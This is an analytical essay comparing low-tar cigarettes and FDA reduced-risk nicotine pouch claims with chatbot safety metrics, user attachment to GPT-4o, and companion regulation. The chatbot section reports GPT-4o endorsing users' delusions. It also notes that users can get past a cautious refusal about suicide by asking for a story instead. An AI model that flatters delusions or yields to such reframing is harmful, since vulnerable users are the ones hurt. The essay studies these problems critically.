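Smokers puffed harder on weaker cigarettes, which made the tar test almost meaningless for comparing brands. The test was unrealistic and would have understated everyone's tar anyway, but it could still have shown which brands delivered less if people had smoked them all in the same way. Manufacturers made it easy to puff harder while keeping the official figures low. A more realistic machine would have exposed some of this, but no single puffing routine can represent people who change how they smoke from one brand to the next.

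### Lung cancer risk while tar fell

The clearest evidence on disease comes from two large studies by the American Cancer Society. The first began in 1959 and the second in 1982, after the average tar rating had fallen sharply. Smokers' death rate from lung cancer was much higher in the first six years of the second study than in the first six years of the first, while the rate among people who had never smoked was unchanged.

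Smokers in the second study had generally smoked more cigarettes a day and for more years, especially the women. Adjusting for these differences made the increase smaller but did not remove it. A study of British doctors found a similar trend. Lung cancer deaths among the smokers were 19% more frequent in the 20 years after 1971 than in the 20 years before, although British cigarettes had also become much lower in tar.

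These results don't prove that low-tar cigarettes were more dangerous than the old ones. Many people had quit by the 1980s, and those who still smoked may have been more heavily addicted or have started smoking heavily at a younger age. But if the new cigarettes had been much safer, the results should have shown some sign of it.

Trends among younger British men are harder to reconcile with this conclusion. Among men in their early thirties, the death rate from lung cancer fell by roughly 85% over several decades, while the share who smoked only about halved. Peto and colleagues suggested that lower tar might be part of the reason. The National Cancer Institute doubts this, because the death rate had dropped almost to that of people who never smoked, and most young British smokers still used brands with at least 10 milligrams of tar. It thinks the explanation is that fewer boys were smoking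 heavily in their early teens. That is plausible, but there is little data on how much British teenagers smoked, so the question remains open.

### Why early studies found a lower risk

From the late 1960s, many studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. A later review, *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, combined many of these results and estimated that people who smoked only filtered cigarettes had a 31% lower risk of lung cancer than people who smoked only unfiltered ones.

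One likely reason is that the two groups differed in other ways. Low-tar smokers tended to be better educated and more concerned about their health. They were also more likely to quit. In the first American Cancer Society study, people who were smoking low-tar brands in 1965 were more likely than other smokers to have stopped by 1972. In studies that recorded smoking habits only at the start, the benefits of quitting would have looked like benefits of low-tar cigarettes.

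The other problem came from adjusting for the number of cigarettes people smoked a day, which was supposed to make the comparison fairer. Suppose a woman who smokes 20 regular cigarettes a day switches to a light brand and needs 25 to get the same amount of smoke. Her risk has not changed, but the adjustment compares her with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes and take in more smoke than she does. The light brand therefore looks safer than it is. Surveys in California suggest that this bias was real, since smokers of the weakest brands smoked about 20% more cigarettes a day than smokers of medium ones.

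The National Cancer Institute says only that these problems may explain the apparent benefit. The later review can't settle whether the benefit was real either, because it pools the same kind of studies and many of their results include the same adjustment. Filtered cigarettes may have been slightly less harmful than unfiltered ones. The reduction in the review was clear for squamous cell carcinoma but not for adenocarcinoma, both common types of lung cancer.

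### The smokers who might have quit

Low-tar brands could do harm even if each cigarette was no worse than before, because some people switched to them instead of quitting. A report on a 1968 tobacco research conference distinguished a "health reassurance" cigarette from one designed to have as little biological effect as possible. The industry mostly made the first kind and advertised it to smokers who were thinking of quitting.

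According to the National Cancer Institute's *Low-Tar Cigarettes*, a summary of Monograph 13, surveys showed that the smokers most worried about their health or most interested in quitting used light and ultra-light brands. Compared with people who keep smoking, those who quit become better protected from lung cancer each year for 15 to 20 years, while those who switch brands and compensate for the lower nicotine gain almost nothing.

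Nobody knows how many people would have quit if light cigarettes had not existed. Many of the low-tar smokers who had stopped by 1972 probably chose a low-tar brand because they already wanted to quit, so their stopping doesn't show that these brands helped. The National Cancer Institute found no evidence that switching helps people quit. If a light cigarette is as dangerous as a regular one, anyone who postponed quitting because of it was worse off.

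### The 2006 judgment and the bans on "light"

The US government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999, in *United States v. Philip Morris*. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had broken a civil law against racketeering, or running an organised scheme of illegal acts such as fraud. Her 1,682-page opinion described decades of deception about the dangers of smoking, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

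The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* prohibited the companies from describing any cigarette as "low tar", "light", "ultra light", "mild" or "natural", or with any other word that implied a lower risk. They also had to publish corrective statements, including one that low-tar and light cigarettes had no significant health benefit and another that the companies had manipulated the design of cigarettes to ensure the best delivery of nicotine.

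The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Philip Morris announced an appeal and said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence". Higher courts upheld the main findings, but the appeals kept the statements out of newspapers and off television until 2017 and 2018.

The European Union banned "light", "mild" and similar terms on cigarette packets from 2003. In 2008, the FTC withdrew its support for the machine test. A US law passed in 2009 banned the terms from 2010, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approves the claim.

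These laws removed the words, which many brands have since replaced with colours, but left the holes in the filters. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (2024) tested 24 popular cigarettes sold in Australia and found ventilated filters in 23. Red varieties had the least ventilation, blue ones more and gold ones the most. Cigarettes with more ventilation produced less tar on a standard machine test similar to the FTC's, but ventilation made no clear difference on a more intense test that takes larger puffs and covers the holes.

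Ventilation may even have made cigarettes more harmful. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design had increased lung adenocarcinoma, and pointed to ventilated filters. Song and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*, a review of scientific studies and industry documents. As CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes* explains, they suggest that the holes change how the tobacco burns, producing more toxic smoke, and lead people to inhale more of it. They want the FDA to consider restricting or banning ventilation.

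Manufacturers still have a reason to use filter ventilation in the European Union, where the law limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide, as measured by machine. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* (2025), a study of French smokers, describes ventilation as one of the main ways manufacturers meet those limits.

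## What must a reduced-risk nicotine claim prove today?

The 2009 US law that banned the terms "light" and "mild" lets tobacco companies advertise a product as less harmful only if they convince the FDA first. In June 2026 Swedish Match, a subsidiary of Philip Morris International, did this for 20 versions of ZYN, a small pouch of nicotine and flavouring that users hold in the mouth. The company may now tell customers that using ZYN "instead of cigarettes" lowers their risk of mouth cancer, lung cancer, heart disease, stroke, emphysema and chronic bronchitis.

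### The tests in section 911

The full rules appear in the FDA's *Section 911 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. A company needs an order from the FDA before it can sell a tobacco product with any statement, direct or implied, that the product is less harmful than another or exposes users to less of some substance. For a claim about disease, the company must show that the product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will do two things:

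1. It will significantly reduce harm and the risk of disease for individual tobacco users.
2. It will benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco.

The words "actually used" rule out the kind of machine tests that made low-tar cigarettes look safer. Under the second test, a true claim can still fail, because the FDA has to consider how many people would switch to the product when they would otherwise have quit tobacco, how many non-users would start, and how the product compares with approved medicines for quitting. The advertising must also let the public understand the claim and what it means for their health overall.

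Applicants must submit all their research, including unfavourable results, and the FDA consults a scientific advisory committee. An order lasts for a fixed period, during which the company must report every year on how people use the product and what they believe about it. The FDA must withdraw the order if the evidence no longer supports it.

Companies can take an easier route for products without long-term health studies. They may then claim only that the product contains less of a substance or exposes users to less of it, and they must show that consumers won't mistake this for proof of lower risk. ZYN received the harder-to-get order for claims about disease, although nobody has yet done a long-term study of nicotine pouches.

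### Fewer poisons, as much nicotine

ZYN contains nicotine extracted from tobacco but no tobacco leaf, and users don't burn it. The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026), the scientific review behind the order, covers tests for 42 harmful or potentially harmful substances. Levels of 36 were too low to measure. The FDA found that levels of the other six, which included nicotine and formaldehyde, were either no higher than in comparable smokeless products or too low to be a likely health risk.

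Swedish Match also tested 198 healthy adults in Sweden, who used only its pouches, only snus (a moist oral tobacco), only cigarettes or no tobacco for two weeks. The pouch users had far lower levels of several carcinogens in their bodies than the smokers, and their levels were generally close to those of the people who used no tobacco. But they took in at least as much nicotine as the smokers. The participants had chosen their own products, and their pouches were on average stronger than the 20 American ones, so the study is better evidence about pouches in general than about these versions of ZYN.

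Someone who finds a pouch too weak can use another one without inhaling smoke, so compensation does much less damage than with cigarettes. It could still make the user more dependent on nicotine. The FDA expects ZYN to be less addictive than cigarettes. The Swedish study suggested that pouches might be about as addictive, but the FDA gave this result no weight because the company hadn't shown that it applied to the American products.

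### Swedish snus as a stand-in

The company relied on studies of snus to assess long-term risk. It argued that ZYN users absorb nicotine in the same way as snus users and in similar amounts, but with fewer poisons, so their risk of disease should be no higher. The FDA agreed. The table shows the main figures in its review. Each compares users of a product with non-users, so 1 means no difference. The smoking figures count only deaths, except the one for mouth cancer.

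| Disease | Risk for snus users | Risk for smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth cancer | 0.90 | About 11 |
| Lung cancer | 0.8 | 25 |
| Stroke | 1.04 | 2 |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 1.27 | 2.5 to 3 |

The first three snus figures are consistent with no added risk. For emphysema and chronic bronchitis, the FDA relied on studies that found no link with smokeless tobacco and on the fact that users inhale no smoke.

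The case for pouches is weakest on heart disease. Snus users who had never smoked were 27% more likely to die of cardiovascular disease than people who had never used tobacco. Other differences between the two groups might explain some of this, but nicotine raises heart rate and blood pressure in the short term. The claim still holds because it compares ZYN only with cigarettes, which are much worse.

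Paediatric, heart and lung groups joined the American Cancer Society's advocacy organisation, ACS CAN (2026), in opposing the comparison of ZYN with snus. They argued that the law requires a separate analysis of each product, and that the two differ in toxicology, flavours, marketing and number of users. The difference in toxicology mostly favours ZYN, since snus contains measurable amounts of two tobacco carcinogens, one of which the tests could not detect in ZYN. Flavours and marketing affect who starts using a product, so they matter more to the second test in section 911 than to a smoker who switches.

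The evidence that a smoker who switches completely will be better off is therefore strong, though indirect. Axios' *FDA allows ZYN to sell pouches on health benefits* reports that scientists generally accept the wording of the claim. Most of the dispute is about what people will do after reading it.

### Do smokers know that they have to stop smoking?

A man who smokes 15 cigarettes a day and adds a pouch during meetings is using ZYN as well as cigarettes, so the claim does not apply to him. The FDA relied on a study from the application for General Snus, another Swedish Match product, to find out whether smokers understand this. The claim for General Snus was identical apart from the brand name. Researchers asked smokers how many cigarettes a day they could smoke while also using snus and still lower their risk of disease, and the correct answer was zero.

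| Group | Correct without the claim | Correct with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Young adult smokers | 45% | 56% |
| Older smokers | 34% | 44% |

The claim clearly helped, but 44% of the younger smokers and 56% of the older ones still did not give the right answer after reading it. The FDA considers this adequate, which seems lenient when the whole benefit depends on that condition.

Tobacco researchers at UCSF had raised the same problem with the earlier claim, arguing in *FDA should not renew modified risk granted order* that people may take "instead of cigarettes" to mean that they can use both products. The FDA allowed more explicit wording in 2023, when it let a brand of snuff advertise a lower risk of lung cancer for smokers who "switch completely", according to the National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Modified Risk Claims for ZYN Nicotine Pouches* (2026).

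For its new study of the ZYN claim, Swedish Match showed 3,450 adults an advertisement with or without the claim. It did not ask them how many cigarettes a user could still smoke. Among smokers, 48% of those who saw the claim thought ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes, compared with 44% of those who did not. The company didn't assign people at random or report whether the difference was statistically significant. More reassuringly, 82% of smokers rejected the idea that ZYN was risk-free.

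The claim did not change anyone's intention to use ZYN, or smokers' intention to quit. That is good news about non-smokers, but it gives little reason to expect the claim to persuade smokers to switch. The FDA reasonably points out that people saw the advertisement only once, and that a fifth of the smokers already used pouches and so had less room to become more interested. But if repeated advertising can persuade smokers when a single viewing can't, it might also persuade people who have never smoked.

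### How many users give up cigarettes?

In a September 2022 national survey of American adults, 25% of nicotine pouch users were current smokers, 34% had quit smoking and 41% had never smoked. Critics are right that most users are not former smokers. But many of those who had never smoked may have used other tobacco products, such as e-cigarettes. Among adults who had ever tried a pouch, fewer than 2% had never used any kind of tobacco.

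These figures may be out of date. In 2022, 0.4% of adults used pouches, while a different survey, with a broader definition of use, put the share at 2.1% in 2024. People who started between those years may have had less experience with tobacco than earlier users.

Swedish Match's best evidence of switching is a ten-week study of people who already used ZYN. Among the 346 participants with reported results, the share who also smoked fell from 15.9% to 8.1%, or from about 55 people to about 28.

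But 49% of the ZYN users left the study early, and the company reported switching only for those who finished. If smokers dropped out at the same rate as the other users, and everyone who left kept smoking, about a quarter of the smokers gave up cigarettes, rather than half. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether people stay off cigarettes.

In a larger survey by the company, 42% of 1,266 ZYN users recalled smoking in the weeks before they started on ZYN, and 15% were smoking when they answered, typically five or six months later. This is encouraging, but smokers who used ZYN were much more intent on quitting than smokers who didn't use it, so some of them might have stopped anyway. The early studies of low-tar cigarettes had the same problem. The FDA concluded only that some smokers find ZYN a suitable substitute, and the data support that.

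### Teenagers and small children

In 2025, 1.7% of American middle and high school students said they currently used nicotine pouches, and about seven in ten of these users named ZYN as their usual brand. Among high school students, the share rose from 1.4% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2025, though it barely changed between 2024 and 2025. In another survey, of students in grades 10 and 12, use doubled from 1.3% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024.

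These are small numbers, but young people's habits can change quickly. In the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high school students who used e-cigarettes rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, then dropped to 7.8% by 2024. Restrictions on flavours, a higher legal age for buying tobacco and the pandemic may all have contributed to the fall, but their effects are hard to separate. Youth smoking continued to decline during the vaping boom, but many teenagers became regular users of nicotine.

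*Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), the FDA's order letter, criticises the company's sponsorship of sports and concerts, and its rewards programme with expensive prizes, as tactics "known to be appealing to youth and young adults". The FDA requires the company to monitor use among people under 21, but only recommends that it avoid influencers and branded merchandise, and limit sponsorship to events for adults.

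In *FDA Clears Zyn* (Colliver, 2026), UCSF researchers warn that the claim gives the industry a powerful new way to attract young users. The evidence for this is indirect. Studies of similar claims have mostly found no immediate effect on young people's intentions, but young people who think a product is less harmful are more likely to try it later.

Very young children face a different danger, because they can swallow the pouches. American poison centres received 181 reports of nicotine pouch exposure in the second quarter of 2022 and 906 in the first quarter of 2025. Where the age was known, about three-quarters of the cases involved children under five. The centres recorded no deaths and only three cases with life-threatening or similarly severe effects, but they could not follow up about half of all cases.

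### Stronger pouches under the same name

On 21 August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the sale of 11 ZYN ULTRA pouches, ten with 9 milligrams of nicotine and one with 11. The June order covers only pouches with 3 or 6 milligrams. The FDA (2026) said when announcing it that the order applies to specific products rather than to the brand.

Neither decision allows ZYN ULTRA to carry the claim. A company must apply separately to sell a tobacco product and to call it less harmful, and the August announcement grants only permission to sell. The original ZYN pouches went through the same two stages. When the FDA authorised their sale in January 2025, it said the company could not yet make reduced-risk claims about them.

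Shoppers may not notice the distinction. The approved sentence refers to "ZYN", and someone who reads it in an advertisement could easily assume that it also covers ZYN ULTRA. That assumption might be correct for poisons, since the FDA found that the stronger pouches also contain very little of most harmful substances. But the company has not yet had to show how the claim would affect people's use of a pouch with up to 11 milligrams of nicotine. A stronger pouch may satisfy heavy smokers who find the others too weak, but it could also make a newcomer dependent sooner.

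### What earlier orders allowed

The FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* lists every product with permission to make such a claim. Before ZYN there were only four groups.

| Product | First order | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|
| General Snus | October 2019 | Lower risk of the same six diseases |
| IQOS, which heats tobacco without burning it | July 2020 | Less exposure to harmful chemicals after a complete switch |
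| VLN, a cigarette with very little nicotine | December 2021 | Less nicotine |
| Copenhagen Classic Snuff | March 2023 | Lower risk of lung cancer after a complete switch |

VLN is almost the reverse of ZYN, because it removes most of the nicotine and keeps the smoke. The FDA therefore required a prominent statement that less nicotine does not make a cigarette safer. IQOS lies between the two. It produces fewer harmful chemicals than a burning cigarette, but the FDA lets its maker advertise only lower exposure to those chemicals, not a lower risk of disease.

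These orders show that the FDA adjusts claims to fit the evidence, but they don't show as clearly whether the claims improve health. The FDA has renewed the orders for General Snus and IQOS, but UCSF objected that Swedish Match had presented no evidence that the snus claim would make smokers switch completely. Nearly seven years after the first snus order, the ZYN review still describes only a possible benefit from repeated advertising.

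### Evidence from Sweden and from e-cigarettes

Supporters of harm reduction, the policy of moving people who won't quit nicotine to less dangerous products, often point to Sweden, the only European Union country where shops may sell snus. In a 2023 European Commission survey, 8% of people in Sweden said they smoked, compared with 24% across the Union. Snus probably helped many Swedish men quit smoking or avoid starting.

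ACS CAN calls the "Swedish experience" misleading and of limited relevance to ZYN. A comparison between countries can't separate the effect of snus from that of Sweden's other measures against smoking, and Swedes were using snus long before anyone promoted it as a substitute for cigarettes. Sweden shows that a country can have many nicotine users and few smokers, but not that an advertising claim will produce the same result elsewhere.

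Randomised trials of e-cigarettes provide firmer evidence that smokers will accept a substitute. In 2019 Hajek and colleagues reported a trial in which 886 people at English stop-smoking clinics received either e-cigarettes or nicotine replacement products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 10% of the other group. But most of those who quit smoking with e-cigarettes kept using nicotine. At one year 80% of them were still vaping, while only 9% of those who quit with the other products were still using them.

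The participants wanted to quit and received counselling, unlike most people who buy ZYN. UCSF (2026) noted in its comment to the FDA that Swedish Match has not shown that ZYN helps people quit, and that the FDA has not approved it for that purpose. The order forbids the company to advertise ZYN as a way to stop smoking. Glantz (2026) argues in *FDA should not authorize marketing ZYN nicotine pouches as having lower risk* that consumers will still take the reduced-risk claim to mean that ZYN helps people stop smoking.

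### How many new users would one switch outweigh?

Both sides want fewer people to die from smoking, but they disagree about how to weigh smokers who switch against people who would otherwise have used no nicotine. The figures for cardiovascular deaths allow a rough calculation, which is not the FDA's own. Suppose that pouches are exactly as risky as snus:

- A smoker has 2.5 to 3 times the normal risk, so a complete switch to 1.27 times removes between 1.23 and 1.73 times the normal risk.
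- A new user who has never smoked goes from the normal risk to 1.27 times, which adds 0.27.

On these assumptions, the benefit of one smoker switching completely to pouches outweighs the harm from roughly five or six new users. Including cancer and lung disease would favour pouches further, because snus seems to add little or no risk of either. But the calculation treats everyone as the same age and assumes that a former smoker's extra risk disappears. It also gives no weight to addiction, which many critics regard as a harm in itself. A smoker who uses pouches without giving up cigarettes adds nothing to the benefit, and one who takes up pouches instead of quitting nicotine altogether counts as a loss.

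If many smokers switch completely, the case for the claim is very strong. Morgan (2026) welcomes the order on free-speech grounds in *A Hard-Won FDA Permission for Truthful Tobacco Risk-Reduction Speech*. There is also a health argument for openness, because smokers who don't know that pouches carry a lower risk have less reason to switch. In the company's own study, fewer than half of the smokers who saw no claim thought that ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes, although pouches produce no smoke.

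ACS CAN (2026) responded to the order by accusing the FDA of putting industry profits ahead of public health, and pointed to flavours' appeal to young people. France, Belgium and the Netherlands have gone further and banned the sale of nicotine pouches, according to Generation Without Tobacco's *The FDA allows the "modified risk" label for several flavored nicotine sachets*. A ban protects teenagers who would otherwise have started, but it also takes a less dangerous product away from smokers while cigarettes remain on sale.

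The FDA has much stronger evidence that the claim is accurate than that it benefits the population. The order lasts five years, until June 2031, unless Swedish Match applies again and the FDA renews it. The renewed order for General Snus lasts eight years; the ZYN order is shorter partly because much about people's behaviour remains uncertain. Swedish Match must now study ZYN users at several points in time to find out who starts, who continues to smoke and who switches completely, and whether they know that the lower risk depends on giving up cigarettes.

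## Does the nicotine record apply to chatbots?

Low-tar cigarettes did better and better on the official test for three decades without making smokers safer. Chatbots now do better on tests of delusion and dependence, and the tobacco record suggests an argument for not relying on those scores:

1. Tests can differ from real use in ways that make a product look safer than it is.
2. Users can restore what a safeguard removes.
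3. A claim that a product is safer can draw people in, or keep them from stopping.
4. Harm may therefore stay the same, or even grow, while test scores improve.

For chatbots, there is good evidence that tests differ from real use, mixed evidence that users restore what safeguards remove, and almost no evidence about safety claims. Any one of these effects could cancel an improvement if large enough, so the argument doesn't depend on all three.

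### How far test scores can mislead

The smoking machine puffed the same way on every cigarette, but people puffed harder on the weaker ones. Replays of old conversations are similarly rigid. If a new model declines to log the grey van's movements, the replay still continues with the message the man wrote to a chatbot that had agreed with him. In real life he might drop the subject, press harder or open a different app. The simulated users in OpenAI's newer tests do react to replies, but they don't come back the next night or leave for a competitor.

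An unrealistic test can still rank products correctly, though. The smoking machine failed to do so, because smokers took in almost as much nicotine from the brands with the lowest machine readings as from those with the highest. Nobody has found a similar failure in chatbot tests. GPT-5 also did much better than GPT-4o when Kirgis and colleagues tested both in the ChatGPT app, which suggests the improvement reaches the product people use.

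Most chatbot tests overstate how often models fail because researchers choose difficult conversations, whereas the smoking machine understated what smokers inhaled.

### What users did when GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, so the switch was partly a safeguard, though mainly a product launch.

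Within hours, users were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some wrote as if someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. It later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

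Subscribers could use GPT-4o again for tasks such as brainstorming, but not reliably for the conversations that worried OpenAI most. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the app could switch to a different model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. About 8% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about changes of this kind.

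OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of about 800 million users, it is about 800,000 people. The percentage also understates demand, because only paying subscribers could choose their model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out. Protests grew again, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected partly to the newer model's colder personality.

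Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
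| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, so they represent the most committed users. Lai studied a smaller set from the first nine days, in which two people read every post, and found a similar mixture. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to argue in terms of rights (28% versus 15%). Part of the anger was about having no say in the decision, and an equally warm replacement might not have prevented that part.

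### Compensation or a reasonable preference?

Smokers compensated for weaker cigarettes by changing how they smoked. The closest equivalent for chatbot users would be moving to a warmer or less restricted chatbot, and there is very little data on how many did. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's model or access to GPT-4o through the developer interface. Lai also found few stories of switching, and suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. But when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, according to an earlier study that Lai cites.

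Posts under a hashtag for saving a model are a poor place to look for people who have left, because someone who moved to a companion app in August 2025 had little reason to keep campaigning. Neither study tracked what users did, so the number who switched could be small or large.

Going back to GPT-4o was a kind of compensation for some users. It endorsed delusions far more often than its successors, at least until OpenAI began redirecting emotional conversations. These users wanted warmth, good ideas and a familiar manner, and few were asking for delusions. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a study of Japanese and English comments on the switch, quotes one user who "cried all morning" and another who made the ordinary customer complaint that the new version "struggles with reasoning".

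The revolt is therefore better evidence of a reasonable preference than of compensation, though for a strongly attached user it could reflect both. A smoker who puffs harder on a light cigarette also has a preference, but satisfying it brings back the tar because tar and nicotine come in the same smoke. Warmth and delusion are easier to separate, since developers can train a model to be warm when giving emotional support and firm about false beliefs.

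OpenAI responded by trying to provide the warmth in a safer model. It adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes in its title the complaint that the successors had lost their empathy. If warmth is like nicotine and delusion is like tar, then these models resemble a nicotine pouch more than a light cigarette, because users get what they want with less of the harm. The comparison fails for emotional dependence, because the warmth itself may cause the harm. If a safeguard against dependence reduced a model's warmth, a lonely user could use the controls to restore it.

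Users can also compensate without changing models, as a Marlboro Light smoker can by drawing another 10 millilitres per puff. They may need to write only one more sentence. For example, someone who gets a cautious answer to a direct question about suicide could learn to ask for a story instead, which leading models were often too willing to write in Transluce's tests. Nobody knows how often people do this, but developers could find out by checking what users write after a refusal.

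### Do safety claims keep people using chatbots?

People who worried about their health were especially likely to choose light cigarettes, and some of them might otherwise have quit. The woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner could make a similar mistake. She might decide to use the chatbot less, then read that an update has sharply reduced bad replies about emotional reliance, and keep using it as much as before. Even an accurate announcement could leave her worse off, because her problem was the number of evenings she spent with the chatbot.

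There is no direct evidence that this happens. Researchers could test it by showing an announcement to a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users and comparing how much both halves used the chatbot over the following months. The study behind the ZYN claim found no change, but it measured only intentions after a single advertisement, so researchers should be cautious about copying its method.

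Companies also market companion chatbots as a way to relieve loneliness, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. So far, the trials support a claim of brief relief but not of lasting benefit. A standard like the one for reduced-risk tobacco products would require evidence that lonely users were better off months later.

False reassurance probably does less harm to the average chatbot user than it did to smokers. Almost every smoker would have benefited greatly from quitting, but many people lose little or nothing by continuing to use a chatbot. The danger is mainly to people who already have a reason to stop.

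### How growth could cancel a better score

Even if nobody compensates or misreads a safety claim, total harm can grow because people use chatbots more. More users, more risky exchanges per user or more harm per failed reply can offset a fall in the share of replies that fail.

In *DelusionEval*, the share of delusional replies fell by a factor of 3.2, from about 50% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Suppose the number of users grows by a factor of 1.5, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. Total harm would then return to its original level if the product of risky exchanges per user and harm per failed reply grew by a factor of 2.1 (3.2 divided by 1.5).

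That could happen without any dramatic change, if users had 50% more risky exchanges and each failed reply did 40% more damage. In the British experiments on political opinions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was roughly 40% more persuasive than the August 2024 version, so a single update can increase persuasiveness by that much. But a reply that is 40% more persuasive doesn't necessarily do 40% more psychological harm.

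The answer also depends heavily on which failures we count. The table repeats the calculation for two narrower kinds of reply, assuming the same growth in users.

| Kind of reply | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Improvement | Growth in the other two factors that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any delusional reply | About 50% | 15.6% | 3.2-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Endorsing a delusion | 36.7% | 1.2% | About 30-fold | About 20-fold |
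| Expressing romantic interest | 50.0% | 21.1% | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

Growth alone is unlikely to undo the progress in reducing how often chatbots endorse delusions, because that would take a 20-fold rise, which is hard to imagine. A 1.6-fold rise is much more plausible, especially if people come to enjoy talking to chatbots more.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of real harm. The percentages come from conversations that had already gone badly wrong, and OpenAI's estimates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations are thousands of times smaller than 15.6%. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large.

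The calculation uses only the ratio between two rates, but that ratio may also be different outside the test. If a developer fixed nearly all the glaring failures that researchers collect but left most of the subtle ones, the improvement in daily use would be smaller than 3.2-fold. New users may also differ from existing ones. If the extra 400 million people mostly want recipes and help with spreadsheets, they will add far fewer risky exchanges than the formula assumes.

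### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that chatbots do a great deal of good. People use them to learn, work and write, and some find support that they can't get elsewhere. A shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Even advocates of strict regulation acknowledge some benefits. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a study in which 3% of participants said that the companion app Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. So although getting everyone to give up cigarettes would be a great success, a policy that drove everyone away from chatbots would hurt many people.

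Chatbots also have no toxin in common. Ambrose argues that tobacco and alcohol harm children whatever the brand, because all the products contain the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ. Ambrose is right, and the scores in *DelusionEval* show how large the differences are. But this is a reason to judge each chatbot by its behaviour, and it doesn't excuse the makers of harmful ones.

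Chatbots deliver no toxin, so researchers have no agreed unit of dose. They could calculate compensation in smokers because they could compare the fall in nicotine intake with the fall in the machine's reading. For delusional replies, the test reading fell by 69%, from 50 to 15.6. Nobody has published the fall in intake, which would be the drop in the number of such replies a vulnerable person receives in, say, a month. If that number had fallen by only 20%, compensation would be 1 − (20 ÷ 69), or 71%. Even in a perfect count, a vague remark about awakening would count the same as support for a plan to confront the neighbours. For dependence, it isn't clear whether to count minutes, messages, expressions of affection or evenings away from friends.

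Smoking also endangers a large share of smokers, while serious harm from chatbots may fall on a small minority. If ten of every 1,000 users have 1,000 risky exchanges a year and the other 990 have one each, the ten account for 91% of all risky exchanges. Doubling the number of casual users would add only 9% to the total. A safeguard that failed only for those ten people would miss 91% of the risky exchanges, even if its average score across users was good.

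Developers have one major advantage over tobacco companies, which could not watch people smoke at home or alter a cigarette after selling it. OpenAI can study conversations on its own service and change the model for everyone at once, as it did when it withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025. But an error reaches everyone just as quickly, and no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A sudden change can also distress users who are attached to a model, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

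Observing users helps the public only if companies act on what they see or let others examine it. Belli (2026), who co-founded what became Twitter's machine learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies began giving outside researchers access to internal data but could withdraw it at any time because US law did not require it. Tobacco companies also knew far more than the public did about how people used their products, and the public saw much of the evidence only decades later.

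### Should regulators treat companions as a health risk?

Bernstein, writing for the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation, argues for public-health regulation of companion chatbots. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for a medical purpose. Bernstein proposes judging software by its effect on health instead. Before launching a companion, companies would have to show that it works within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

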